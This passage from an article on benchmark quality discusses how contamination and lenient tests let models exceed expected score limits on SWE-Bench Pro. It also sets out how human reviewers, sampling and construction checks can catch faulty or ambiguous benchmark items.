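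A model can exceed the limit if it has learned what the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points, that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter that was not in the task description. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the software had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. It had evidently learned about the change in training, so contamination allowed it to solve a faulty task.

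Broken tasks don't always lower scores. If no model could pass any of the 249 tasks that engineers called broken in SWE-Bench Pro, the highest possible score would be 65.9%, yet the best models reached 80.3%. This is partly because some tests are too lenient. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, that was the fault the engineers cited most often. Even if models could pass all of those, the limit would be 75.3%, so the best models must also have passed other tasks the engineers called broken. The models may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

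### What people still have to do

Before an item enters a benchmark, at least two people who did not write it should try to solve it without seeing the answer key. If they reach the answer in the key, the item is solvable and its wording is probably clear. If they agree on a different answer, the key may be wrong, and if they disagree, the item may be ambiguous. For programming tasks, someone also has to check whether a competent engineer could infer from the description everything the hidden tests require.

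Agreement among models can't replace expert review, because models can share mistakes, as panels of AI graders do. Zhai and colleagues treated agreement only as a reason to look more closely at an item, and left the decision to experts.

Human review takes time. Phan and colleagues did not require reviewers to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. Two people spending five minutes each on 2,500 questions would need about 417 hours in total, and at an hour each they would need 5,000. AI can reduce this work by choosing which items people see first. On SWE-Bench Pro, the automatic filter cut the engineers' reviews from a possible 3,655 to 1,430. Designers should still have people review a random sample of the items the filter passes, because otherwise nobody knows what it misses.

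When AI produces more items than people can solve, they can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample. *MisleadQA* (2026), a benchmark that puts questions in misleading contexts, had two people independently check each of 150 finished items, and both approved 149. If the sample is representative, the true share of faulty items could still be nearly 4%. The reviewers assumed that the underlying facts were correct, so they checked whether the texts supported the intended answers but not whether those answers were true.

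When an item is too hard for any available person to solve, people can still check how the question was built from the answer, for example by multiplying the two factors or reading the program that applies the hidden rule. They can also solve smaller items from the same program to find out whether the instructions make sense. These checks can confirm the answer key, but they don't provide a human baseline. If the benchmark is meant to contain tasks that people can do and models can't, people have to solve the actual items.
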